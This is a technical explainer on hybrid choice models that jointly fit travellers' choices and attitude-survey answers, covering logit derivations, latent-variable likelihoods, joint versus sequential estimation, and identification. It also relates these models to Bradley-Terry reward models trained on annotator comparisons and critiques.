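# Joint models of choices and stated attitudes, and what they imply for reward models trained on critiques

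## Choices, stated attitudes and reward models

A hybrid choice model, also called an integrated choice and latent variable (ICLV) model, is a statistical model that jointly explains the choices people make and their answers to questions about their attitudes. Transport economists use such models to study, for example, whether people who express concern for the environment are more willing than others to leave the car at home when price and travel time are the same.

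Developers of large language models now collect a similar mixture of data. They show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better, and in some projects they also ask for a written explanation. They use these data to train a reward model, which scores responses as people would, and then use the scores to train a language model or select among its outputs. The two fields share some mathematics, and researchers in both face the question of whether adding what people say to what they choose reveals more about what they value.

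### Random utility

Both fields start from the random utility model. Each option has a utility for the person choosing, a number for how much she wants it, and she picks the option with the highest number. The researcher knows only part of what goes into that number. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, write the utility that person $n$ gets from option $i$ as

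$$U_{in} = V_{in} + \varepsilon_{in}.$$

Here $V$ is the systematic part, which the researcher computes from things like fares, travel times and the traveller's income, and $\varepsilon$ is an error. They use the economist Charles Manski's list of the error's sources: unrecorded features of the option, unrecorded features of the person, measurement mistakes, and imperfect stand-ins for the real variables.

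The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) describes an old disagreement about the source of the error in choice models. Psychologists treat choice itself as random, while the economist Daniel McFadden treats it as deterministic and attributes the error to the analyst's incomplete information. Only in McFadden's view would a person necessarily make the same choice again in exactly the same circumstances. Both views lead to the same formulas.

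To get a formula, take two options, A and B, and write $\Delta$ for $V_A - V_B$, the gap in systematic utility. The person picks A when $V_A + \varepsilon_A > V_B + \varepsilon_B$, or in other words when $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + \Delta$. Turning that into a probability requires a distribution for the errors. The usual assumption is that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which an error falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Suppose A's error happens to be $x$. Then A wins with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+\Delta)})$. Averaging over every possible $x$, and substituting $t = e^{-x}$ along the way, gives

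$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} e^{-e^{-x}} e^{-e^{-(x+\Delta)}}\,dx = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

This is the logit probability for two options. A derivation from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, offers a shortcut: the difference between two independent Gumbel errors with the same spread follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is exactly this function. Multiplying top and bottom by $e^{V_A}$ puts the result in its other common form,

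$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}.$$

If the gap is 1, then since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, the probability of choosing A is $1/1.37$, or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95, so each further unit raises the probability by less than the one before.

One unit of utility is a bit under four fifths of the standard deviation of a single error, and has no other meaning. A choice probability therefore always reflects how much people care relative to how much noise there is. If the errors were half as spread out, the same difference in fares and travel times would be a utility gap of 2 instead of 1, and 88 people in 100 would choose A instead of 73.

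The errors are assumed to be Gumbel mostly for convenience, since normally distributed errors lead to the probit model, which has no formula as simple. Kenneth Train's textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) recounts that the psychologist Duncan Luce first derived the logit formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities, without starting from random errors. Others then showed that Gumbel errors produce the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974, that logit probabilities imply Gumbel errors, so anyone who uses the formula also accepts the assumption. With data on pairs alone, only the difference between the two errors has to be logistic.

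### The same formula in a reward model

Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as politeness, safety and tone are hard to specify as a single correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring responses, using the reward model's scores in place of annotators' judgments. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because training against an imperfect score can raise the score without improving the answers.

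The standard reward model rests on a formula from 1952 that carries the names of Bradley and Terry. Lambert (2025), in his own *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, works it through. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. The probability becomes

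$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

which is the two-option logit with $r$ in place of $V$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it flatly: the reward-model formulation "is a binary logit model". The annotator takes the place of the traveller, two responses take the place of the train and the car, and the reward is the systematic utility. A response that scores 1 point above its rival should win about 73% of the time.

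Transport economists and reward-model developers build $V$ differently. Economists typically use a few attributes, each with a coefficient they can interpret and debate, such as how much an extra minute on the bus lowers $V$. Developers usually replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. In the simple case that Liu and colleagues use for illustration, this score is a weighted sum of features that the network has computed from the text, and training amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 such features, none of them labelled "accuracy" or "tone". Because the formula is shared, the econometrics of choice carries over to reward models, but the practice of reading values off the coefficients does not.

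### What annotators supply

A comparison is an annotator's judgment of which of two responses is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The comparison records only that the annotator preferred the second answer. The reason could have been the name, the caveat or the fuller reply.

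Companies disclose little about how they collect such data. Lambert calls this collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and says the largest recent public datasets of human preferences come from Nvidia's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these datasets, which has 40,476 samples and involved more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both responses as invalid. Each annotator also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words.

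A critique is a free-text statement of this kind about what is good or bad in a response or a pair of responses. In an invented example, a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Response A is four plain sentences with a date by which the repair should happen. Response B is a full page and quotes a housing law. The annotator marks A as better and writes: "B looks more professional, but the law it quotes does not exist, and the landlord could use that against the tenant. A is blunt but could be sent today." The comparison is a single mark on a scale, while the critique covers accuracy, the consequences for the tenant, tone and readiness for use. It also credits B with looking more professional, which the comparison does not show.

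*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset with longer critiques. Annotators wrote 50 to 250 words about each response and were required to begin with a fixed phrase that graded it from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The argument for this extra work is that a low mark for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is in a response that may be thousands of words long. Models can also write critiques. A generative reward model writes one before giving its verdict, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train such models partly on how closely their critiques match those of human annotators.

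### Tastes that differ between people

The logit described so far gives everyone with the same recorded characteristics the same systematic utility. In a mixed logit, each person still follows a logit, but with her own weights on price, time or whatever else matters, drawn from a distribution across the population. The probability of a choice is the logit probability averaged over that distribution. Suppose half of a group likes long answers and has a gap of 3 in favour of response A, while the other half dislikes them and has a gap of −1. The share choosing A is the average of 0.95 and 0.27, or 0.61, whereas applying the logit to the average gap of 1 would give 0.73. A plain logit fitted to the pooled choices would give an estimated gap of 0.45, which matches neither half. McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes,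 though the averaging usually has no closed formula and researchers have to simulate it.

Most reward models follow the standard arrangement described in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), in which each annotator has their own utility but a single score must fit everyone's comparisons. One exception is *MixDPO* (2026), which adds mixed logit to a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, letting the strength of preference vary according to a distribution.

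Filtering may also remove disagreement before any model is fitted. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair, and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two steps. They took large disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that an annotator had missed something important. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it also removes some of the variation in taste that a mixed logit is designed to measure, and it helps explain why agreement in the finished dataset is so high.

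### Latent variables, likelihood and identification

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from its effects. *Estimating hybrid choice models with Biogeme* (Bierlaire, Ben-Akiva and Walker, 2026), a guide to a software package for choice models, uses the example of pain, which people are often asked to rate from 0 to 10. The rating is an indicator, or noisy sign, of the pain. Utility is also a latent variable, and choices are its indicators.

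Likelihood is used to infer causes from their signs. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 prefer A. For any proposed gap between the responses, the logit formula gives the probability of that outcome. This probability, as a function of the gap, is the likelihood, and the usual estimate is the gap that makes it largest. In this example, the estimate is the logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99. Developers fit reward models on the same principle across thousands of different pairs. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. A reward model that scores the preferred response 1 point higher has a loss of 0.31, and one that scores it 1 point lower has a loss of 1.31.

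The 73 votes determine the gap between the two scores but not the scores themselves. Scores of 3 and 2 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of 103 and 102, and a million more votes would not change that. A model is identified when only one set of parameter values fits the distribution of the data. If a model is not identified, more data of the same kind cannot show which values are correct.

Some failures of identification are easy to resolve. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that fixing the reward of one reference response is enough to single out a best-fitting reward function. This restriction is a normalization, a convention about where to put the zero. Other failures are more serious, because the rival sets of values can have different meanings. They are also easy to miss. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and colleagues (2002), in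 *Hybrid Choice Models*, warn that software will often return estimates for an unidentified model because of rounding and similar accidents, without any sign that something is wrong.

### Why ask people as well?

A model can predict choices very well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. The best-known success of random utility models is an example. In the early 1970s, McFadden's team surveyed commuters around San Francisco before the region's new rail system, BART, opened. The team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

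McFadden's remedy was to ask people more about what they would do in carefully constructed hypothetical choices. Hybrid choice models also use people's answers to questions about their attitudes. Ben-Akiva and colleagues describe the aim as combining "hard information", such as income, with "soft information", such as survey answers that bear on impatience or attitudes to risk. A mixed logit can detect differences between people, and the soft information is meant to explain them.

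Critiques could plausibly help reward models in the same way. In the boiler example, the annotator's two sentences are more useful than the verdict alone. But under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators had to rank responses by overall helpfulness first, then by correctness, then by clarity, and to avoid phrases such as "I think that" when explaining their helpfulness ratings. An explanation written under those rules may be informative about the response but reveal little about what the annotator values.

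## How the joint model of choices and attitudes works

The simplest way to use people's answers to attitude questions is to put them directly into the utility formula, alongside price and travel time. Researchers were doing this by 1978, but it has several problems. Bhat and Dubey (2014), in *A New Estimation Approach to Integrate Latent Psychological Constructs in Choice Modeling*, point out that an answer measures the underlying attitude with error, and that treating it as exact generally biases the estimates. Unrecorded influences on the choice may also affect the answer. Forecasting is difficult too, because future travellers' answers aren't available. Daly, Hess and colleagues (2012), in *Using ordered attitudinal indicators in a latent variable choice model*, add that answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

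In a hybrid choice model, a person's attitude affects what she says and what she chooses, and the researcher infers the attitude from both.

This idea dates from the 1980s. Daniel McFadden's *The Choice Theory Approach to Market Research* (1986) described how to combine choice models with two marketing techniques, attitudinal scaling and perceptual mapping, in one system of latent variables. *Consumer Attitudes and Voluntary Rate Schedules for Public Utilities* (Train, McFadden and Goett, 1987) applied a model with latent attitudes to households choosing between a flat electricity rate and one that varied with the time of day, to estimate how much attitudes to energy conservation mattered. In 2002 Ben-Akiva and colleagues proposed a broader framework, the hybrid choice model, which also allows for mixed logit and for hidden groups of people who decide in different ways. One of their examples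 is household investment. Most households hold no risky assets, although standard models predict that everyone holds some. Impatience and attitudes to risk, which income records don't contain, may explain the difference.

### Attitudes and perceptions

Daly and colleagues describe attitudes as reflecting a person's needs, values, tastes and capabilities, and as forming over time with experience. A perception is a person's view of a particular option, such as how comfortable she thinks the bus is. A traveller has one level of concern for the environment but a separate perception of comfort for each way she could travel.

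A logit depends only on differences in utility between options, so an attitude that adds the same amount to every option has no effect on the choice. It can affect the choice only by making particular options more or less attractive, or by changing the weight a person puts on something like cost. A perception of comfort, by contrast, differs between bus and car, so it can enter every utility with a single coefficient, as a fare does.

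Bahamonde-Birke and colleagues object in *About attitudes and perceptions* (2017) that most papers on latent attitudes treat them as attributes. For example, if concern for the environment enters as a fixed bonus for the train, the bonus is the same for a ten-minute trip as for a three-hour one. If it instead changes the weight on emissions, its effect grows with the emissions that the train saves.

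### Three equations

Researchers surveyed travellers in thinly populated parts of Switzerland in 2009 and 2010 for CarPostal, the postal service's public transport operator. Bierlaire and colleagues use 889 observations from this survey to show how a hybrid choice model works. Each traveller chose between public transport, the car and slow modes such as walking, and responded on a five-point scale to nine statements, for example that fuel should cost more to reduce congestion and pollution, or that the traveller feels uncomfortable close to strangers. The model has one latent variable, which Bierlaire and colleagues interpret as a car-centric attitude.

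A structural equation explains the latent variable by observed characteristics plus an error. Write $z_n$ for the attitude of person $n$ and $w_{n1}, \dots, w_{nS}$ for her characteristics. Then

$$z_n = \psi_0 + \psi_1 w_{n1} + \dots + \psi_S w_{nS} + \sigma\,\omega_n,$$

where $\omega_n$ follows the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the error. The Swiss model has five yes-or-no characteristics. In the joint estimates, car-oriented parents raise the attitude by 0.27 and a high level of education lowers it by 0.53. The other three (low education, being a top manager and having gone to school by car) have no statistically significant effect. The error has a standard deviation of 1.02, so two people with identical characteristics typically differ by more than twice the effect of education. Most of what makes people car-centric is missing from the demographic data.

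A measurement equation describes how the attitude produces each answer:

$$I_{n\ell} = \lambda_{\ell 0} + \lambda_\ell z_n + \sigma_\ell\,\upsilon_{n\ell}.$$

Here $I_{n\ell}$ is the answer to statement $\ell$, and $\upsilon_{n\ell}$ is another standard normal error. The loading $\lambda_\ell$ measures how much the answer changes with the attitude. For the statement about fuel prices, Bierlaire and colleagues set the intercept to 0 and the loading to −1. This normalization fixes the attitude's origin, unit and direction. On average, someone with an attitude of −4 should answer 4, and someone with an attitude of −2, who is more car-centric, should answer 2. The estimated loading is −0.58 for wanting more public transport even if taxes rise, and +0.31 for discomfort near strangers.

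The answers are very noisy measures of the attitude. The joint estimates imply that, among people with the same characteristics, the attitude accounts for about half of the variation in answers about fuel prices, a quarter for the statement on public transport and taxes, and under 2% for "I use the time of my trip in a productive way". Putting that last answer into a utility formula in place of the attitude would mean using almost pure noise.

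The choice equation is the logit with the attitude added to the utility of the car:

$$V_{\text{car},n} = \alpha_{\text{car}} + \beta_{\text{time}}\,T_n - C_n + \beta z_n, \qquad P_n(i \mid z_n) = \frac{e^{\mu V_{in}}}{\sum_j e^{\mu V_{jn}}}.$$

$T_n$ is the driving time and $C_n$ is the fuel cost. Because the coefficient on cost is −1, utility is in Swiss francs, and $\mu$ converts francs into the units of the logit. The parameter of interest is $\beta$. If it were 10, one extra unit of car-centric attitude would raise the utility of driving as much as a 10-franc cut in fuel cost. The utilities of public transport and slow modes contain no attitude term.

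### From three equations to one likelihood

The likelihood is easier to understand if the attitude has only two levels. Suppose half the population are car lovers and half are not. Car lovers drive with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.4. When shown a statement praising cars, 70% of car lovers agree, as do 20% of the others. A car lover therefore both drives and agrees with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, and anyone else does both with probability $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. The researcher doesn't know who is a car lover, so she averages the two probabilities, which gives a likelihood of 0.32 for a person who drives and agrees.

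Multiplying is valid only if car lovers who agree with the statement drive as often as car lovers who disagree, and the same holds among everyone else. This assumption, that choices and indicators are unrelated once the latent variable is given, is called conditional independence. Choices and indicators are still related across the whole population. In the example, 60% drive and 45% agree, so 27% would do both if the two were unrelated. The actual share is 32%, and the attitude accounts for the entire difference of 5 percentage points.

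With a continuous attitude and nine statements, the calculation has the same two steps. For any given value $z$ of the attitude, the researcher multiplies the probability of the person's choice by the probabilities of her nine answers. She then averages the product over all the values that the attitude might have, weighting each by how likely the structural equation makes it for someone with those characteristics:

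$$L_n = \int P_n(i_n \mid z)\,\left[\prod_{\ell=1}^{9} g_\ell(I_{n\ell} \mid z)\right] f(z \mid w_n)\,dz.$$

The function $f$ is the normal density from the structural equation. When the answers count as continuous numbers, $g_\ell$ is the normal density from the measurement equation,

$$g_\ell(I_{n\ell} \mid z) = \frac{1}{\sigma_\ell}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{I_{n\ell} - \lambda_{\ell 0} - \lambda_\ell z}{\sigma_\ell}\right),$$

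with $\phi$ the standard normal curve. Statisticians call the averaging "integrating out" the latent variable, since $z$ no longer appears in the result. The estimates are the parameter values that maximize the sum of $\ln L_n$ over all respondents.

As with a mixed logit, the computer has to approximate the integral. It draws a value of $\omega$ at random, works out the corresponding attitude, and multiplies the choice probability by the nine answer densities. It then repeats this with new draws and averages the products. With 50,000 draws, Bierlaire and colleagues' joint model took an hour and a half to estimate, compared with 1.4 seconds for a logit of the choices alone.

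Each additional latent variable adds a dimension to the integral. Bhat and Dubey report that a single run of such a model typically takes about a day, so most researchers have settled for a few latent variables. They propose using normal errors in the choice equation, so that the integral's dimension does not depend on the number of latent variables. Their method took 30 to 80 minutes on simulated samples of 500 to 2,000 people.

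Many surveys ask each person for more than one choice. Daly and colleagues analysed a survey of British internet users, in which each respondent faced eight choices between rail journeys with different security measures, and could also refuse to travel by rail. The model had two latent variables, distrust (of business, technology and authority) and concern for privacy, liberty and security. Four questions measured distrust and three measured concern. With repeated choices, the product inside the integral contains all eight choice probabilities as well as the answers:

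$$L_n = \int \left[\prod_{t=1}^{8} P_n(i_{nt} \mid z)\right]\left[\prod_{\ell} g_\ell(I_{n\ell} \mid z)\right] f(z \mid w_n)\,dz.$$

In this survey, $z$ stands for the pair of latent variables. Their values stay the same across a respondent's eight choices, which is why one person's choices resemble each other. Integrating over $z$ separately for each choice would treat one respondent as eight unrelated people.

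### Agree/disagree scales

The measurement equation above treats an answer of 1 to 5 as an ordinary number. It takes the step from 1 to 2 to be as large as the step from 3 to 4, and nothing stops it from predicting an answer of 5.6. Daly and colleagues replaced it with an ordered logit. In this version the respondent has an underlying degree of agreement,

$$I^*_{n\ell} = \lambda_{\ell 0} + \lambda_\ell z_n + \sigma_\ell\,\upsilon_{n\ell},$$

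which nobody observes. Thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$ cut the line into five intervals, and she reports the number of the interval that her agreement falls in. If the error follows the logistic distribution, with cumulative curve $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the probability that she answers $m$ is

$$P(I_{n\ell} = m \mid z_n) = F\!\left(\frac{\tau_m - \lambda_{\ell 0} - \lambda_\ell z_n}{\sigma_\ell}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{\tau_{m-1} - \lambda_{\ell 0} - \lambda_\ell z_n}{\sigma_\ell}\right),$$

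with $\tau_0 = -\infty$ and $\tau_5 = +\infty$. This probability takes the place of $g_\ell$ in the joint likelihood, and everything else stays the same. A normal error instead of a logistic one gives the ordered probit.

Bierlaire and colleagues also fitted this version to the Swiss data, using one set of thresholds for all nine statements and requiring them to be symmetric around zero. The estimated thresholds were −2.17, −0.50, 0.50 and 2.17. For a traveller with an attitude of 0, the probabilities of answering 1 to 5 to the statement about fuel prices are then about 10%, 27%, 25%, 27% and 10%. For a traveller with an attitude of 2, about one standard deviation more car-centric, they are 46%, 36%, 11%, 6% and 2%.

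The interval for an answer of 3 is 1.0 wide, while those for 2 and 4 are each 1.7 wide, so the assumption of equal steps was wrong for these data. It made little difference to the results. The loadings kept their signs, and only one changed much in significance. That loading, for a statement about the pleasure of showing off beautiful things, was indistinguishable from zero in the continuous version and clearly positive in the ordered one. Bahamonde Birke, in *Analyzing the continuity of attitudinal and perceptual indicators in hybrid choice models*, finds that the two versions predict choices about equally well when the relative variability of the latent variable is low, and recommends checking this before treating answers as continuous. The ordered logit took three hours to estimate, twice as long as the continuous version.

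### Estimation in two steps or one

Before computers could easily handle the joint likelihood, researchers often estimated the model in two steps, and some still do. Bierlaire and colleagues used both sequential and joint estimation on the Swiss data. In the sequential version, they first fitted the structural and measurement equations to the answers, ignoring the choices. They then fixed the structural equation at those estimates and fitted the choice model, averaging over the attitude's distribution. In the joint version, they estimated all the parameters together.

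The sequential estimate of $\beta$ was 3.80 francs (p = 0.101), which is weak evidence that the attitude matters. The joint estimate was 9.79 francs (p < 0.001). For a traveller who is evenly split between car and bus, one extra unit of car-centric attitude raises the probability of driving from 50% to 57% using the sequential estimates and to 67% using the joint ones. The value of an hour's driving time hardly differed between the two methods, at 26.2 and 27.3 francs.

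Unlike the joint method, the sequential method does not use a traveller's own answers when fitting the choice model. Two people with the same education and the same kind of parents get the same distribution of attitudes, even if one wants higher fuel prices and the other strongly opposes them. The answers contribute only the average relation between attitude and characteristics, and the size of the error. The estimate of $\beta$ then depends mainly on whether the kinds of people who tend to be car-centric also tend to drive.

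The car-lover example has no characteristics, and the sequential method fails completely. Knowing that half the population are car lovers and that 60% of people drive isn't enough to tell whether the two groups drive 80% and 40% of the time or both drive 60% of the time. The joint model can tell because 32% of people both drive and agree, compared with the 27% expected if driving and agreeing were independent. The difference, 0.05, equals one quarter (the variance of a half-and-half split) times the gap between the groups in agreeing, which is 0.5, times the gap in driving. The gap in driving must therefore be 0.4, so the groups drive 80% and 40% of the time.

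The full model works in much the same way. Among people with the same characteristics, the attitude varies only through its error, with variance $\sigma^2$. If all the errors are independent, then

$$\text{Cov}(I_\ell, I_m) = \lambda_\ell \lambda_m \sigma^2, \qquad \text{Cov}(I_\ell, U_{\text{car}}) = \lambda_\ell\,\beta\,\sigma^2.$$

The covariances among the answers, together with the normalization, give the loadings and the spread of the attitude. Given those, the covariance between an answer and the utility of the car gives $\beta$. Utility is not observed, but its covariance with the answers can be inferred from how the answers differ between people who drive and people who don't. Of the two Swiss versions, only the joint one uses this covariance.

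If $\beta$ were zero, the joint likelihood would split into one part for the choices and one for the answers. Fitted separately, these parts have log-likelihoods of −508.62 and −13,029.98, which add up to −13,538.60. The joint model has one more parameter, $\beta$, and reaches −13,512.63. Twice the improvement is 52, far above 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed only one time in 20. When the attitude enters the choice model sequentially, the log-likelihood of the choices rises from −508.62 to −507.57, and twice that improvement is only 2.1, which is below 3.84.

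This comparison is safer than comparing p-values, because the two versions use different formulas for the standard errors. The standard error on driving time falls from 9.01 to 4.71 between them, even though the estimate barely changes. The sequential standard errors also leave out the uncertainty from the first step, as Bierlaire and colleagues warn.

Coefficients from different versions need some care as well, because the unit of the attitude changes with the measurement equations. The joint estimate of $\beta$ is 9.79 when the answers count as continuous, 5.30 with the ordered logit and 8.20 with the ordered probit, which looks like serious disagreement. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of the attitude's error puts them on the same footing:

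| Version | $\beta$, francs per unit | Standard deviation of the error | Francs per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, continuous answers | 3.80 | 1.00 | 3.8 |
| Joint, continuous answers | 9.79 | 1.02 | 10.0 |
| Joint, ordered logit | 5.30 | 2.13 | 11.3 |
| Joint, ordered probit | 8.20 | 1.34 | 11.0 |

The three joint versions agree closely, and the sequential estimate is the odd one out.

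It is not obvious which estimate to believe. If the model is correct, both methods should approach the same value in large samples, with the joint estimate more precise. But the joint estimate is higher than the sequential one by 2.6 times the latter's standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. Education and upbringing may affect travel in ways unrelated to attitudes, which the Swiss utilities do not allow for. If highly educated people were less attached to cars but more often had jobs far from a bus stop, the sequential method would give a small estimate of the effect of attitudes. Alternatively, the answers and choices may be related for some reason other than the attitude, which would inflate the joint estimate. Bierlaire and colleagues say in their conclusion that joint results are not automatically more valid as descriptions of behaviour.

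In a cruder two-step method, the researcher computes a single attitude score from each person's answers and characteristics, then enters it in the choice model as if it were exact. This does use the person's own answers to explain her choice, but Bhat and Dubey show that it is generally inconsistent, meaning that the bias remains however large the sample. The part of the attitude that the score misses ends up in the error of the choice equation, and because a logit measures utility only relative to noise, the other coefficients shrink. Train and colleagues avoided this in 1987 by using the whole distribution of the attitude given the indicators.

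How much the shrinkage matters depends on how variable the attitude is. *Is sequential estimation a suitable second best for estimation of hybrid choice models?* (Bahamonde-Birke and Ortúzar, 2014) finds that a correction works when the variability from the latent variable is small compared with the error of the choice model, but isn't guaranteed to work well when it is large. For the Swiss attitude, this variability looks fairly small. In the joint estimates, the attitude's error shifts the utility of the car by about 10 francs, while the logit error in a comparison between two options has a standard deviation of about 25. Ignoring the attitude's error would shrink the other coefficients by roughly 7%. *Sequential and simultaneous estimation of hybrid discrete choice models* (Raveau, Álvarez-Daziano and colleagues, 2010) is more favorable to the sequential approach. It found both methods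 unbiased on travel data from Santiago and on synthetic data, but reported problems when using the estimates to value travel time.

### The weight on conditional independence

The joint method gets its extra power from the covariance between answers and choices, so a lot depends on where that covariance comes from. Without conditional independence, the formula has another term:

$$\text{Cov}(I_\ell, U_{\text{car}}) = \lambda_\ell\,\beta\,\sigma^2 + \sigma_\ell\,\text{Cov}(\upsilon_\ell, \varepsilon_{\text{car}}).$$

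The added term is the covariance between the error in the answer and the error in the utility of the car. Bierlaire and colleagues set it to zero, as do Daly and colleagues, who assume that all the errors in their model are independent. The answers must also be independent of one another given the attitude. If several statements have something else in common, such as a reference to government policy, part of what the researcher calls a car-centric attitude may be an opinion about government.

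The data offer a partial check: because there are nine statements and only one $\beta$, the nine covariances with the choice should be proportional to the nine loadings. If one statement's covariance is out of proportion, the model fits worse. But an outside influence that moves all nine answers in proportion to their loadings doesn't worsen the fit, and its effect is included in the estimate of $\beta$. The influence wouldn't have to be strong. On the joint estimates, among people with the same characteristics, the answer about fuel prices has a correlation of only about −0.27 with the car's advantage in utility over another option, and the correlations for the other statements are weaker. A habit of adjusting one's opinions to match how one already travels could plausibly be that strong.

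## What fixes the unit and meaning of a latent attitude

The estimates of $\beta$ for the Swiss travellers depended on the unit of the attitude. Fares are measured in francs and journey times in minutes, but a car-centric attitude has no natural unit, so the researcher has to choose one.

It has no natural zero or direction either. Suppose a researcher replaces the attitude $z$ with $z^* = c + kz$, where $c$ is any number and $k$ is any number except zero. The measurement and choice equations absorb the change:

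$$\lambda_0 + \lambda z = \left(\lambda_0 - \frac{\lambda c}{k}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{k}\, z^*, \qquad \alpha + \beta z = \left(\alpha - \frac{\beta c}{k}\right) + \frac{\beta}{k}\, z^*.$$

If a researcher multiplies everything in the structural equation by $k$ and adds $c$ to the intercept, every answer and every choice keeps the same probability. Adding $c$ moves the origin, the size of $k$ changes the unit, and a negative $k$ turns a car-centric attitude into an aversion to cars. Because all these versions have the same likelihood, Bierlaire and colleagues warn that without a normalization the standard errors are unreliable and the search for a maximum may be unstable.

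### Reference indicators

Each latent variable needs exactly two restrictions, one to fix its origin and one to fix its unit. Bierlaire and colleagues recommend setting a reference indicator's intercept to 0 and its loading to 1 or −1, as they did with the statement about fuel prices. One unit of attitude then equals one point on that statement's answer scale.

The statement about public transport and taxes, which had an estimated loading of −0.58, could equally have set the unit. Giving that statement a loading of −1 would change $\beta$ from 9.79 to 16.9 francs and the standard deviation of the attitude's error from 1.02 to 0.59. Their product would stay at 10 francs per standard deviation. Readers therefore need to know which statement set the unit to interpret the figure of 9.79.

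Neither restriction determines whether the variable measures feelings about cars or, say, distrust of government. That interpretation depends on the wording of the statements with large loadings.

Another way to set the unit is to fix the spread of the attitude. Bhat and Dubey give the error in the structural equation a variance of 1, which makes the size of $\beta$ depend on which characteristics the model includes. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 in a model without characteristics, and the researcher adds some that explain 36% of the variance in the attitude. The standard deviation of the remaining error is 0.8 of the old unit. Setting it to 1 reduces $\beta$ to 8, although nobody's attitude or behaviour has changed. Budziński and Czajkowski (2022), in *Endogeneity and Measurement Bias of the Indicator Variables in Hybrid Choice Models*, avoid this by setting the total variance of the attitude to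 1, including the part that characteristics explain. Fixing a variance still leaves the direction open. Reversing the signs of the attitude, all its loadings and $\beta$ gives an equally good fit, so two runs of the same program can return estimates with opposite signs.

### Extra restrictions for ordered scales

An ordered logit or probit adds an unobserved degree of agreement for each statement, which also has no natural origin or unit. Adding 5 to a respondent's agreement and to every threshold doesn't change her answer, and neither does doubling her agreement, the thresholds and the error. The researcher therefore needs two more restrictions. Bhat and Dubey set the lowest threshold to 0 and the error variance to 1.

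Bierlaire and colleagues stress that these restrictions apply to each set of thresholds rather than to each statement. Their nine statements share one set, so the Swiss model needs four restrictions, two for the attitude and two for the thresholds. If every statement had its own thresholds, the model would need 20.

Some convenient restrictions fix the origin but also add assumptions. The Swiss model makes its four thresholds symmetric around zero, which leaves two free numbers, whereas fixing the origin alone would leave three. The extra restriction assumes that strong agreement is as far from neutral as strong disagreement, which the data could contradict. Sharing thresholds across statements is also an assumption about how people use the scale.

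### How many indicators are enough?

Once the unit is fixed, the researcher still has to find out how strongly each answer reflects the attitude. Take three indicators with loadings of 1, $a$ and $b$ and independent errors, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the attitude. Suppose the covariances between the answers are

$$a\sigma^2 = 0.8, \qquad b\sigma^2 = 0.6, \qquad ab\sigma^2 = 0.48.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels both loadings:

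$$\sigma^2 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.48} = 1.$$

It follows that $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$. The variances of the answers don't help determine these values, because each includes its own unknown error variance. All three covariances are needed to determine the three unknowns, which leaves none to test the model. The nine Swiss statements have 36 covariances for eight loadings and one variance, which leaves 27 degrees of freedom for testing the model.

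With the same numbers, suppose a researcher keeps the first loading at 1 but also sets $\sigma^2$ to 2, which is one restriction too many. To match the first two covariances she needs $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.3$, which imply a third covariance of 0.24, half the actual value. Either restriction alone would be an arbitrary choice of unit, but under both, no values of $a$ and $b$ fit the data.

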